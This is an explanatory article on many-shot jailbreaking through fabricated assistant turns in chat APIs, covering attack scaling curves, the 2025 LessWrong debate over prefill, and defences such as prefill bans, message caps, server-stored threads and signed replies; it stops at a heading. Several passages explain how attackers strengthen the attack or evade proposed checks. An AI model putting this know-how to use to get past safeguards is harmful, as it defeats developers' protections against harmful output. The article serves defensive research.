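# Defending language models against long fabricated conversation histories, and whether the defences hold at hundreds of turns

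## What a fabricated conversation history is, and the dispute over defending against it

A chat model is a large language model (a program that predicts how a text continues) that its developer has trained further to answer messages as an assistant. Companies sell access to chat models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive replies. With most of these APIs, the software sends the whole conversation with every request, including the model's earlier replies, and it can replace the real replies with invented ones. An attacker can therefore write a history in which the model has already complied with dozens or hundreds of harmful requests, and put the request he wants answered at the end.

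Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce material that its developer trained it to refuse. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker places many examples of harmful compliance before the real request. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) studied this attack in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, using prompts with hundreds of such examples. The attack exploits in-context learning, in which a model adapts to patterns in its prompt without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). Companies and researchers have proposed a fair number of defences, but they have tested most of them on one or a few fabricated replies. How far those results carry over to hundreds of replies is an open question.

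### How a chat model receives a conversation

A language model's API usually keeps no record of a conversation between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default. The model appears to remember earlier messages because the developer's program sends the full history with each request. The program then appends the model's reply, adds the user's next message, and sends everything again. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement for the GPT models.

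The history is sent as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. The system role is for the developer's instructions on how the model should behave, the user role for the person's messages, and the assistant role for the model's replies. Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running open models, explains in its guide *Chat templates* that a chat model, like any other language model of its type, continues a sequence of tokens, the word-pieces into which software cuts a text. Software called a chat template therefore joins the messages into one long sequence and puts tags around each to show whether the system, the user or the assistant wrote it. For many models, it then adds a marker that opens a new assistant message. The model continues from there, and it writes a reply because replies follow that marker in its training data. If the template leaves the marker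 out, the model may continue the user's message instead.

Role tags are conventions that differ from model to model. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models, both built on the base model Mistral-7B, that use different tags and would perform drastically worse with each other's. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports its experiments on Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose format puts a header naming the role before each message and an end marker after it.

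The assistant tag records the role that the caller gave a message, not who wrote it. If a caller invents a reply that matches, word for word, one the model really gave, the template turns both into the same tokens. Anthropic tells developers in its guide, "Earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude," and the guide's own example includes one that the developer wrote. Anthropic's *Request and response examples for the Messages API*, from the time of Claude 3 Opus in 2024, already allowed "synthetic" assistant messages. Developers have ordinary reasons to write these messages, such as showing the model a few samples of the format they need.

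Both companies now also offer to keep the history on their own servers. Anthropic has message threads, still in beta, which expire five minutes after the last request. OpenAI lets a developer store a conversation as a lasting object, or link a request to the previous response by its identifier. These features are optional, and callers can still supply the message list themselves. A person typing into the ChatGPT or Claude.ai consumer apps, however, cannot insert an invented history under the assistant's role tag.

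### Three things called "prefill"

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "prefill", which people use for at least three ways of attributing to a model text it did not write. A defence against one of them may do nothing against the others.

A reply prefill is the opening of the model's current reply, which the caller writes and the model continues. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide from when the company recommended the technique, gives a harmless example. The user asks for the assistant's favourite colour. The caller then starts the assistant's answer, saying that it has no favourite but would pick green if it had to, and stops at the word "because". The model only has to supply reasons for green. The template omits the marker that would close the last message, so the model continues mid-sentence instead of starting a new message.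 A prefill can also make the model skip the reasoning that newer models write before they answer. Hugging Face notes that a prefilled answer closes the reasoning block before generation starts, and on Claude 4.5 and earlier models Anthropic's API treats extended thinking as off whenever the request contains a reply prefill.

A fabricated turn is a complete past message that carries the assistant's role tag although the caller wrote it. In OpenAI's example, a knock-knock joke, the developer sends three messages at once: the user's "knock knock", the assistant's "Who's there?", and the user's "Orange." No model generated the assistant's message, but the model has it as context when it starts a new reply. A history with dozens to hundreds of fabricated turns is a long prefill.

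Now suppose somebody types the same joke into a single user message, with "User:" and "Assistant:" in front of the lines as ordinary text. This is an embedded dialogue. The role tags around the message mark all of it as the user's, including the lines labelled "Assistant:". *Many-shot jailbreaking*, Anthropic's public summary of the attack, describes "a faux dialogue between a human and an AI assistant within a single prompt". That fits an embedded dialogue most naturally, but it also fits a list of fabricated turns, since the whole history reaches the model as one sequence. The difference matters in practice. Abhinav Pola, a participant in the dispute described below, reported from a small test of his own that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused far less often when the invented exchanges had real role tags than when they were plain text.

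Published sources use "prefill" in different ways. Anthropic's current guide uses it only for an assistant message that comes last in the message list. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, use it for earlier assistant messages that somebody has inserted or edited, and call a model's ability to notice this "prefill awareness". Two sources that disagree about whether a system is robust to prefill may therefore both be right.

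### Shots, turns and tokens

Length is also measured in inconsistent units. A shot is one demonstration, consisting of a request and a reply. As a fabricated exchange, it takes two messages, one under the user's tag and one under the assistant's. A hundred shots therefore make a hundred fabricated turns and two hundred messages, before the real request. "Turn" is a looser term because some writers count every message as a turn and others count each exchange, which can halve or double a figure without anyone noticing. If the hundred shots are instead pasted as an embedded dialogue, they make up one message and contain no fabricated turns.

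A model's context window is the largest number of tokens that a single request can use, and OpenAI counts the input, the output and any reasoning towards it. In Anthropic's examples, a two-word greeting comes to 12 input tokens, and adding a one-word reply and a short question brings the total to 30. Hundreds of exchanges that short would fit in almost any context window, but hundreds of detailed replies may not. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* gives a context window of 8,192 tokens for its model, while OpenAI gives 128,000 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Divided among 300 shots, each a request and its reply, the smaller window allows about 27 tokens per shot and the larger about 427, and role tags and the final answer must also fit within the window. An experiment in the smaller window can therefore reach hundreds of shots only if each exchange is about a line long, so it cannot test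 a defence against hundreds of long, detailed replies.

### The exchange on LessWrong

LessWrong is an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. Evan Hubinger, who works on stress-testing alignment at Anthropic and co-wrote *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, used his page there, *evhub's Shortform*, to ask what Anthropic should do differently. The part of the discussion about prefill took place in January and February 2025.

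Ted Sanders of OpenAI suggested that Anthropic disable prefilling in its API. He wrote that prefilling was a known way to jailbreak models and that, as far as he knew, no model defended against it perfectly. OpenAI had disabled it for safety even though customers loved the extra control. He thought all the major providers might plausibly adopt the same rule, but that the longer some held out, the more likely everyone was to abandon it. He acknowledged that prefilling perhaps adds little to the harm people can already do with other jailbreaks.

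Another commenter disagreed, more with the proposal's priorities than with its facts. The commenter argued that disabling prefill is not on the "cost-robustness pareto frontier", meaning that a company could get the same robustness with fewer drawbacks, or more robustness with the same drawbacks. In the commenter's view, AI companies should not generally prioritise jailbreak resistance over their other concerns except as practice for later, more serious problems, and disabling prefill would not be useful practice. The commenter also suspected that removing prefill would reduce direct harm now but raise risks in the long run. However, the commenter conceded that once models become somewhat better at helping people make biological weapons, responsible conduct probably does require robustness to jailbreaks or something like it. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, and this kind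 of objection weakens as models become more capable.

Hubinger replied that he could now give one reason why Anthropic allowed prefilling: "we think Constitutional Classifiers are robust to prefill." Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes these as safeguards that "monitor model inputs and outputs to detect and block potentially harmful content". His claim is about the classifiers, not about whether Claude itself resists a fabricated past. It could hold even if Claude went along with the pattern completely, as long as the classifiers caught the result.

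Pola replied with what he called a nit. Anthropic's public challenge to break the classifiers seemed to allow only one turn of prefill, he wrote, whereas jailbreaks in the wild "will typically prefill hundreds of turns". He knew that people were working on mitigations, linked an example, and was "fairly convinced they will scale". But he doubted that the challenge had gathered a sample representative enough to justify allowing prefill.

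By this point the participants meant different things by "prefilling". When someone in the thread explained it as fabricating a conversational history, Sanders replied that he meant the half-finished reply that the model continues, and added that OpenAI, too, allowed fabricated past responses. A request has only one current reply to prefill, so Pola's hundreds of turns have to be fabricated past turns, which Sanders's rule would still have allowed. Anthropic's API now returns an error when a request to any model after the Claude 4.5 generation ends in a reply prefill (the guide does not give a reason). This is roughly the rule that Sanders described at OpenAI in 2025, since callers can still write the earlier assistant messages and so fabricate a long history.

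### Pola's three claims

Pola's few lines contain three separate claims, and they need different kinds of evidence.

One claim is that real attackers typically use hundreds of fabricated turns. He gave no data for this in the comment. Elsewhere in the thread he described a 100-shot experiment of his own, but such an experiment can show at most that a long prefill works on a particular model, not how often attackers use one. The companies that run the APIs could measure this from their logs. The worry behind the claim probably doesn't depend much on the frequency, though, because attackers choose the length of the history. If one-turn attempts fail and two-hundred-turn attempts succeed, attackers have good reason to switch to the longer ones, whatever they mostly do today.

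Pola also criticised the challenge's method, on the ground that it "seems" to allow only a single turn. He argued that the sample had to represent jailbreaks in the wild, so his criticism depends on his unsupported claim about frequency. The criticism does not need that claim if the challenge is judged by whether it covered what the API permits, because a single-turn test does not cover histories that may fill the context window. This is not evidence that the classifiers fail on long histories, but it means the challenge could not have shown whether they do. Someone on Anthropic's side might answer that a safeguard that inspects the output does not depend on how the model produced it, so one turn is as good a test as three hundred. That may be right, but it is a further hypothesis that needs its own test.

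The remaining claim is that the mitigations will scale. Pola conceded this to the other side, again without giving data. He said he was "fairly convinced", but the linked example shows only that a mitigation existed, not that it works at three hundred turns. He also did not say what he meant by scaling. A defence might stop the attack at any length that fits in the context window. Or it might only increase the number of turns an attacker has to write, so a patient attacker with a large enough window would still succeed.

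## Why more turns make the attack stronger, and what it means for a defence to scale

Whether a defence scales depends on how quickly the attack gets stronger as the conversation gets longer. Researchers measured this in 2024 on models that are now old, and the curve they reported is still disputed in later studies.

### What the 2024 experiments measured

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil and colleagues attacked Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. They ran most experiments on Claude 2.0 and used up to 256 shots. Some test requests asked for harmful help, for instance with weapons or disinformation. Others were yes/no questions about malign personality traits such as psychopathy. Still others were harmless questions that the demonstrations led the model to answer with insults.

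On Claude 2.0, the attack failed with five shots and worked consistently with 256. On the personality questions, around 128 shots were enough for it to work on every model. On the harmful requests, the share of harmful replies had not levelled off even when prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. The experiments stop at 256 shots, so they cover only part of the "hundreds of turns" in Pola's comment.

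Anil and colleagues measured success in two ways. They used a classifier that recognises refusals to calculate the share of attempts in which the model complied. They also calculated how improbable a particular harmful reply was under the model, given the demonstrations and the request. This second measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), −log P(reply), which they averaged over many requests and many sets of demonstrations. A reply with probability 1 has an NLL of 0, and each additional unit divides the probability by about 2.7. NLL shows changes even when successes are too rare to appear in a sample of replies.

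The NLL of the harmful replies fell along a power law as the number of shots rose. So did the NLL of correct answers on six question-answering tests unrelated to safety, including TriviaQA and LogiQA. The paper presents this as some evidence that the attack uses the same mechanism as in-context learning generally. If it does, a defence that stops the model from learning harmful patterns may also stop it from learning useful ones, such as those in a developer's sample replies.

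The evidence for a shared mechanism is only suggestive, because different processes can produce the same curve. In a simplified model, the paper derives power laws from two mechanisms.

### The formula, and an invented example

The curve has this form:

NLL(n) = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots. At one shot, n^(−α) equals 1, so the NLL starts at C + K. The exponent α determines how fast the NLL falls as shots accumulate. It falls toward the floor K but never below it. When K is 0, taking logarithms gives log NLL = log C − α·log n, which is a straight line on a log-log plot with intercept log C and slope −α, so a larger α means a steeper fall.

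Suppose that K = 0 and that a company treats an NLL of 1 as the danger threshold, because a reply with that NLL has a probability of about 37%. A history reaches the threshold when C·n^(−α) = 1, or n = C^(1/α). With C = 8 and α = 0.5, that takes 8² = 64 shots. A defence that doubles C raises the number to 16² = 256, and one that halves α instead raises it to 8⁴ = 4,096. The table gives the NLL at several lengths, and its last row shows a defence that adds a floor.

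| Invented model | 1 shot | 16 shots | 64 shots | 256 shots | 1,024 shots | 4,096 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 8, α = 0.5, K = 0 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| C doubled to 16 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| α halved to 0.25 | 8 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| K raised to 2 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.13 |

How much a higher intercept helps the defender depends on the slope. Doubling C multiplies the number of shots the attacker needs by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5 but only 2 when α is 1. Anil and colleagues found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents on many tasks. Experiments on one family from 2023 cannot show that this holds for later generations, but if it does, the same increase in the intercept would force the attacker to add fewer extra turns with each more capable model.

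### Why NLL is not the attack success rate

A threshold of 1 makes sense for a one-word answer but hardly for a long one, because the NLL of a reply adds up over its tokens. Several paragraphs can have a very high NLL even if the model is likely to write something similar. In the 2024 plots, some harmful replies have an NLL of several hundred. The model may give that exact wording a low probability but still comply in other words, and a judge who counts successful attacks will count that reply.

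The NLL can also fall without the attack success rate rising. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, added shots to prompts for Llama-3.1-8B and saw the NLL fall consistently while the attack success rate stayed near zero over most of the range. They note that NLL tends to fall with longer contexts anyway. A falling NLL is therefore a reason to keep testing at greater lengths, but testers can't infer the success rate from it and have to measure that directly.

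Even for one-word answers, a steady decline in NLL can look like a sudden jump in success. In the first row of the table, the probability of the harmful answer is 0.03% at one shot, 2% at four, 14% at sixteen, 37% at 64 and 61% at 256. A test that stopped at four shots would show almost no effect, although the NLL had already halved. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) replicates the many-shot results with yes/no questions about personas and reports a curve of this general shape, in which behaviour changes slowly at first, then rapidly around a probability of one half, and then levels off.

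### Three meanings of "scales"

When Pola wrote that the mitigations would scale, he might have meant that they raise the number of turns an attack needs above the permitted length, that they make the attack's success rate rise more slowly as turns are added, or that they keep the success rate bounded at every length. A defence can do one of these and fail at the others.

Raising C is enough to move the threshold. Doubling it puts the threshold at 256 shots, so if an interface accepts at most 200, no caller can send a history long enough to reach it. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might suffice for models with a bounded context, even though the ordinary and targeted safety training they tried left the slope largely unchanged. Limiting the input length can also work, without any change to the model. Anthropic wrote in its public summary that shortening the context window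 is the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but it preferred a solution that let users keep long inputs.

This kind of protection lasts only as long as the limit and the intercept stay the same. If the company raises its limit to 300 shots, the same model is no longer safe. The attacker can also try to lower the intercept by combining many-shot jailbreaking with other jailbreaks, which made it succeed at shorter lengths in the 2024 experiments. If such a combination brought C back from 16 to 12, the threshold would fall to 144 shots, well within the original limit.

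The larger the context window, the more the defence has to raise C. A window of 1,000,000 tokens, which some models already had in 2024, holds about 5,000 shots of 200 tokens each. To keep the threshold above 5,000 shots with α at 0.5, the defence would have to raise C to about 71, almost nine times its original value.

Anil and colleagues would ideally like to flatten the slope. If the exponent were exactly zero, additional demonstrations would not help the attacker. Any exponent above zero, with no floor, only delays the attack, but the delay can be long enough to prevent it in practice. With C = 8 and α = 0.1, the attacker needs 8¹⁰ shots, a little over a billion, which is more than anyone can send. A moderately flatter slope doesn't give the same protection, because the 4,096 shots of the worked example would fit in a large context window if they were short.

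Success stays bounded at every length only if there is a floor. With a floor of K = 2, the probability of the harmful reply never exceeds about 14%. Whether that is low enough depends on how often the attacker can try, since ten independent attempts would give a 77% chance of at least one success. A classifier outside the model, of the kind Hubinger relied on, could also supply the floor. No finite experiment can establish a bound at every length, because a floor appears as a bend in the line on a log-log plot, and the bend may lie beyond the longest history tested.

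A large enough shift in the intercept will protect an interface that enforces a limit of a few hundred turns, even if the slope stays the same. If the permitted length keeps growing, the slope or the floor has to change as well.

### Other curves through the same data

This arithmetic assumes that the power law is right, and the data do not single it out. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, start from a different idea. They treat the model as if it assigned probabilities to several tasks it might be performing, such as continuing the replies of an assistant that refuses or of one that complies. Each task has a prior probability, and each demonstration shifts the odds by Bayes' rule. In a simplified form with two tasks, if every demonstration is r times as probable under compliance as under refusal, then:

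odds of compliance after n shots = prior odds × rⁿ

Their full Bayesian law adds a coefficient for how efficiently the model learns from each example. They compared it with the power law and two other curves on seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and most of the differences in fit were not statistically significant. They also trained small models on artificial data, fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest. The Bayesian law had the lowest normalised error in this test, 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the power law.

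The number of extra shots an attacker needs after an intercept shift depends on the curve. Doubling C from 8 to 16 makes the harmful reply about 3,000 times less probable at one shot, and under the power law the attacker then needs 192 more shots. Under the Bayesian formula, with prior odds of one to a million and r = 2, about 20 shots bring the odds to even. If a defence lowers the prior odds by a factor of 3,000, the attacker needs only about 12 more.

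With an r closer to 1, the figures would be larger, but the defence would still add a fixed number of shots, whereas under the power law it multiplies the number. A defender who extrapolates from a few shots using the wrong curve could therefore badly overestimate the protection. Arora and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered the prior for harmful behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, but that enough examples overcame this.

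More demonstrations can also lower a model's accuracy. With *AdapShot* (2026), a method for choosing how many examples to put in a prompt, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 86% on a test of grammatical judgement using about 60 shots, but 68% with a fixed 256 shots. A one-billion-parameter model fell from 68% with 8 shots to 18% with 128 on easy science questions. These results do not refute the power law, because they measure accuracy on harmless tasks rather than NLL. However, they make it risky to extrapolate far past the last measured point, whether to predict that an attack will succeed or that a defence will hold.

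### Whether length itself does the work

A history of 256 shots contains more demonstrations than one of five, but it is also longer. Kim and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They filled about 128,000 tokens with 128 long exchanges, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones, and compared the results across context lengths on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models. The attack success rate followed the total length more closely than the number of shots. The content of the history mattered less than one would expect if the attack worked through in-context learning. Harmless exchanges worked as well as harmful ones or better, especially on the Llama models.

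As length increased in the main experiments, the success rate peaked at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, declined, and then rose again near the maximum length. This pattern does not fit a straight line on a log-log plot, although the comparison is imperfect because these results are success rates, not NLLs.

The experiments do not fully isolate the effect of length, though. Most of them also included an instruction intended to weaken the model's safeguards, so they measure how well such an instruction works at different context lengths. With an ordinary instruction, the models generally resisted, and the main effect was the rise near the maximum length, where models may be malfunctioning in general. Arora and colleagues discarded the last 10% of every context window because many of their models degraded there. The sharp rise that Kim and colleagues cite as evidence that length matters comes at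 about 131,000 tokens, at the limit of the context window.

Some evidence suggests that content does matter. Kim and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B before instruction tuning and found that harmful demonstrations raised the attack's success rate, while the model resisted well after harmless ones, as the in-context learning account predicts. On Claude 2.0, Anil and colleagues found that demonstrations from one narrow, unrelated category of harm failed where a diverse set succeeded. Kim and colleagues found that topic had little effect, and suggest that the sources of the examples may explain the disagreement, since they used public datasets and Anil and colleagues generated new examples.

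A long prefill can probably exploit two weaknesses. The model learns from the demonstrations, and its safety behaviour may also become less reliable in very long contexts, whatever they contain. A defence that only counters the learning would not address the second weakness.

Results on newer models support the second half of this reading, but they also show that length alone can make a model refuse more as well as less. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) studied agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. It found that performance had degraded sharply by about 100,000 tokens, even in models with windows above a million, such as Grok 4 Fast, which has an advertised window of 2 million. Refusal rates shifted unpredictably, and in some models they rose considerably after the researchers added padding. Length also affects separate safety classifiers, although *LongGuard* (2026) attributes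 most of their drop in performance to the dilution of harmful text among harmless text rather than to absolute length.

### Gradual persuasion and repeated demonstration

In many multi-turn jailbreaks, the attacker adapts each request to the model's real replies instead of fabricating turns. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) asked how much of such a conversation the attack still needs once the attacker has found requests that work.

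The researchers took successful conversations of at most five turns from two automated attack methods, deleted the earliest requests, and sent the rest word for word in a new conversation, where the model wrote fresh replies. The effective horizon is the smallest k for which the last k requests score at least v − ε, where v is the original attack's score and ε is a tolerance. Dividing k by the original number of requests gives a ratio, which is 1 when the attack needed its whole history.

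For conversations of three turns or more, the average ratio was around 0.5 to 0.6. In a larger run with 1,500 harmful behaviours, the 111 attacks that succeeded at the fifth turn needed 51% of their requests on average, or between two and three out of five. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks worked with the last request alone. In further experiments on six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, unfinished attacks also did better when continued from the shortened history than from the full one.

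These ratios may be somewhat too low. The measure takes the shortest sequence that reaches the score, and the model's replies vary between runs, so a short sequence that succeeds by luck pulls the average down. Wei and colleagues suggest repeated replays for a more robust estimate. They also stress that recovering an attack is different from discovering it, since the attacker may have used the deleted turns to work out what to ask.

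Gradual persuasion and many-shot jailbreaking may depend on length differently. In gradual persuasion, the attacker may spend much of the conversation searching for a request that works, changing course in response to the model's answers. Once he finds one, he may not need the earlier turns. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes the whole history before the model answers, and its effect comes from the accumulation of demonstrations, which Anil and colleagues arranged in random order.

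Deleting half of such a history should therefore weaken the attack but not stop it. In the worked example, going from 64 shots to 32 raises the NLL from 1 to 1.41 and lowers the probability of the harmful reply from 37% to 24%.

Some research suggests that earlier turns do matter. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks for testing models, reports that conversations of up to six turns expose weaknesses that single-turn prompts with the same harmful aims miss. However, a different method generated the single-turn prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of turns. *MT-JailBench* (2026) describes a similar problem in comparing multi-turn methods, where one may beat another because it writes better prompts, controls the conversation better or makes more attempts.

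Some contexts involve neither persuasion nor demonstration. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) separates deliberate attempts to change a model's position from material that merely builds up while the model reads or does research. It defines a shift in belief as the difference between the model's answers to the same question with and without the accumulated context. The same comparison would suit long prefills if the control were a harmless history of equal length. With an empty control, the effect of length would be mixed with the effect of the demonstrations.

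The finding that half the history was unnecessary does not carry over to a history of 300 fabricated turns. Wei and colleagues used a handful of turns and let the model write its own replies, whereas in a long prefill the attack works through the fabricated replies. A direct test would replace half of the exchanges with harmless ones of the same length, leave the other fabricated replies unchanged, and measure the success rate again.

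## Checking and marking who wrote each message

A company that serves a model through an API receives the whole message list before the model does, so it can refuse a request based on the list alone. This check doesn't depend on how the model reacts to fabricated turns, and software that can recognise one such turn can recognise three hundred. But the assistant tag only records the role the caller chose, so the company needs other evidence of who wrote each message.

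### What interfaces refuse today

A reply prefill is easy to refuse, because the software only has to check the role of the last message. Anthropic stopped accepting reply prefills after the Claude 4.5 generation, which fits reports that the change came with Claude 4.6. It is also retiring the older models that still accept them. It has retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms, and its API reference page, *Create a Message*, lists January 22, 2027 as the end date for Claude Opus 4.5. Of the models on that page, only Claude Haiku 4.5 would then still accept a reply prefill.

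Kien Do, a software developer at TrendAI Research, compared several other providers in 2026, partly from public statements and partly by sending requests himself. In Amazon's guide to using Claude on Bedrock, *Anthropic Claude Messages API*, the caller specifies the earlier turns and so could fabricate them. The knock-knock example in OpenAI's guide supports what Sanders said in 2025 about past responses, because the developer writes the assistant's line.

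| Interface | Reply prefill | Fabricated past turns | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Accepted up to Claude 4.5, rejected on later models | Accepted | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's API | Rejected | Accepted | Sanders, Do, OpenAI's guide |
| AWS Bedrock | Rejected for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B | Caller supplies the earlier turns for Claude | Do, AWS |
| Google Vertex AI | Accepted for Gemini 2.5 Flash, rejected for Claude Opus 4.6 | Accepted for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Do |
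| Azure OpenAI | Accepted for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, through a proxy | Accepted for the same models | Do |
| Self-hosted open models | Accepted by default | Accepted | Do |

Some of these entries are based on little evidence. The entry for OpenAI's reply prefills relies on remarks by OpenAI employees, and the Bedrock entry relies on two models, neither of them Claude. The Azure entry is also ambiguous, because an interface can accept a list that ends with an assistant message without letting the model continue that message. If the chat template closes the message and opens a new one, the intended reply prefill becomes one more fabricated turn. This may explain Do's finding that models on Azure sometimes backtracked.

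In Do's tests, every model that accepted the reply prefills complied with some of the attacks, most often when the history also contained an invented agreement to do so. But every attack ended in a reply prefill, so the results don't show what effect the invented turns would have without one.

Refusing reply prefills removes a feature that developers used to force replies into JSON or XML, skip introductory remarks, and keep a character consistent in role-play. Anthropic now recommends structured outputs, which constrain a reply to a given format, or instructions in the system prompt, which it warns do not guarantee how the reply begins. The ban can also affect people who are not trying to prefill anything, so Do goes too far in claiming that it has no effect on normal usage. In *Bug: All Claude models fail with HTTP 400*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity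 described sessions that ran for a while and then crashed with the new error. The user suspected that the tool had left an assistant message at the end of the list.

Whatever its merits, the ban leaves a long prefill untouched as long as a user message comes last.

### Capping the number of messages

A provider could also limit the number of messages in a request. Anthropic's limit is 100,000, but the longest attack that Anil and colleagues tried, with 256 shots, needs only 513 messages including the real request. In a context window of a million tokens, 100,000 messages would have an average of ten tokens each, so almost any history would fill the window before reaching the limit.

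The cap would have to be very low to protect the model. In the undefended row of the invented example from the previous section, the probability of the harmful reply is 61% after 256 shots. A cap of 100 messages would still allow 49 shots, which give a probability of 32%. A cap of 20 messages would allow nine shots and lower the probability to 7%.

Caps that low would make the API useless for agents. Each file an agent reads takes two messages, an assistant message requesting the file and a user message returning the result, so an agent that reads fifty files one at a time uses a hundred messages. An attacker can also get around a cap on messages by putting all the shots into one message as an embedded dialogue.

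A cap on only the assistant messages that the caller wrote would be far less disruptive. An agent's own replies wouldn't count towards it, and developers who want to show the model a format can usually do so with a few examples. To enforce this cap, the provider would need to know which messages the model wrote.

### Keeping the history on the server

The provider can know who wrote each message if it stores the conversation itself. With Anthropic's message threads, the first request asks the server to store the conversation under the ID of the model's response. The next request names that response and contains only the new messages. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) date the beta to November 2 and give its benefits as smaller requests and a faster start to the reply. Anthropic does not present threads as a protection against jailbreaks.

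Threads stored on the server could become a defence if the provider made them compulsory and accepted only user messages and tool results from the caller. An attacker could then get a harmful assistant message into the history only by making the model write it. This would exclude fabricated turns however long the conversation, although an attacker could still embed a dialogue in a user message or tool result. At present threads are optional, and one that opens with an ordinary message list could presumably start with invented replies, which the server would then store.

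Compulsory threads would rule out the sample replies that Anthropic tells developers they may write. They would also make it hard to continue a conversation that began with another company's model, to correct a mistake in an earlier reply, or to try several continuations from an edited history. With the current five-minute expiry, a customer who returned the next day would have to start again. Keeping conversations for much longer would avoid this, but it would conflict with the terms of some API customers, which prevent the company from retaining their data.

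### Signing genuine replies

Cryptographic signatures let the provider check a history that the caller stores. When the model replies, the provider uses a secret key to compute a short code from the text and sends the code with the reply. The caller returns both in the next request. If someone has altered the text, the code no longer matches, and they can't compute a new one without the key.

Anthropic already does something like this for Claude's reasoning. The API returns the reasoning that precedes a reply as an encrypted "thinking block", which the developer sends back on later turns. Anthropic says the block's signature lets the API check that the system prompt, the tools and all earlier messages have not changed since the model produced it. If they have, the API rejects the request, or removes the affected blocks if the developer has chosen that option. According to Anthropic's *Preserved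 thinking*, the check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and to accounts opened since August 31, 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

Anthropic introduced the check mainly to counter distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs without permission. A user could get Claude to print the encrypted reasoning by editing the conversation before a thinking block. The check makes that harder, but it does little against a long prefill, because a fabricated turn needs no thinking block, and without one the API has no signature to verify. Anthropic tells developers whose requests fail that they can delete all the thinking blocks and keep the text of each turn.

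An attacker can also put fabricated turns at the start and let Claude answer after them. The signature on Claude's reasoning then covers the fabricated turns too. It is valid, but it shows only that nobody has edited the history since Claude answered, not who wrote it.

A less prominent feature of Anthropic's API comes closer to what a defence would need. When a Claude model breaks off a reply and refuses, the API may issue a token that gives the developer a discount for retrying on another model. The developer can attach the partial reply for the second model to continue. Anthropic says the attached text must match what the first model produced, the rest of the request must be unchanged, and the retry must come within five minutes. The token then allows the developer to prefill that one reply, even on models that normally reject prefills. So Anthropic can already distinguish genuine assistant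 text from invented text, at least for a fragment its model produced moments earlier. This check doesn't cover fabricated turns earlier in the request.

A provider that wanted to extend this to whole histories would have to decide what each signature covers. If it covered only the text of the reply, an attacker could collect genuine replies to harmless questions, such as "Yes, that's fine", and place them after harmful questions, where their signatures would still be valid.

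A signature that covers the whole conversation up to that point prevents this trick, but it also rejects many honest edits, as the check on thinking blocks does. Developers often put the current time into the system prompt and update it with each request, which invalidates every thinking block in the conversation. Deleting an old reminder, or replacing the oldest turns with a summary while keeping the recent ones word for word, invalidates the blocks that follow. Anthropic had to provide substitutes, including system messages that developers can add partway through a conversation and a service that summarises old turns on the server, and software that had managed its own history for years needed rewriting.

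As a compromise, the signature could cover each reply together with the user message it answered. Developers could then delete old exchanges, but an attacker could not pair a reply with a new question. The attacker could still select and repeat genuine exchanges, but would first need to get the model to actually comply.

Signature checks also depend on the route a request takes. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, tells its customers that the provider serving a request determines whether the check on Fable 5.1 applies. A conversation that began with another company's model would have no signature that Anthropic could verify. Rejecting every unsigned reply would therefore break much the same uses as compulsory threads. A less strict rule would accept unsigned replies but ensure the model treats them as the caller's words.

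### Models that anyone can download

None of these measures constrains people who run a model on their own computers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose weights are published by its developer, also controls the software that builds the token sequence. They can write any history under any role tag, and no company counts their messages or checks signatures. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) point out in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that these models support reply prefill natively, so users have no ban to get around.

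Such a person may soon have a context window of a million tokens to work with. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a window of that size, and Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by November 4, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, a developer that has released its weights is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards than one that hosts the model.

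Protection then has to be in the weights. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, and reports that the model scored 81.0% on an internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without such measures. Nobody has independently verified these figures. Making a model more compliant through its history doesn't give it knowledge it lacks, so this kind of protection doesn't obviously weaken with the number of turns. But the score dropped by less than ten points, so the model kept most of the ability.

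### Marking the author at every token

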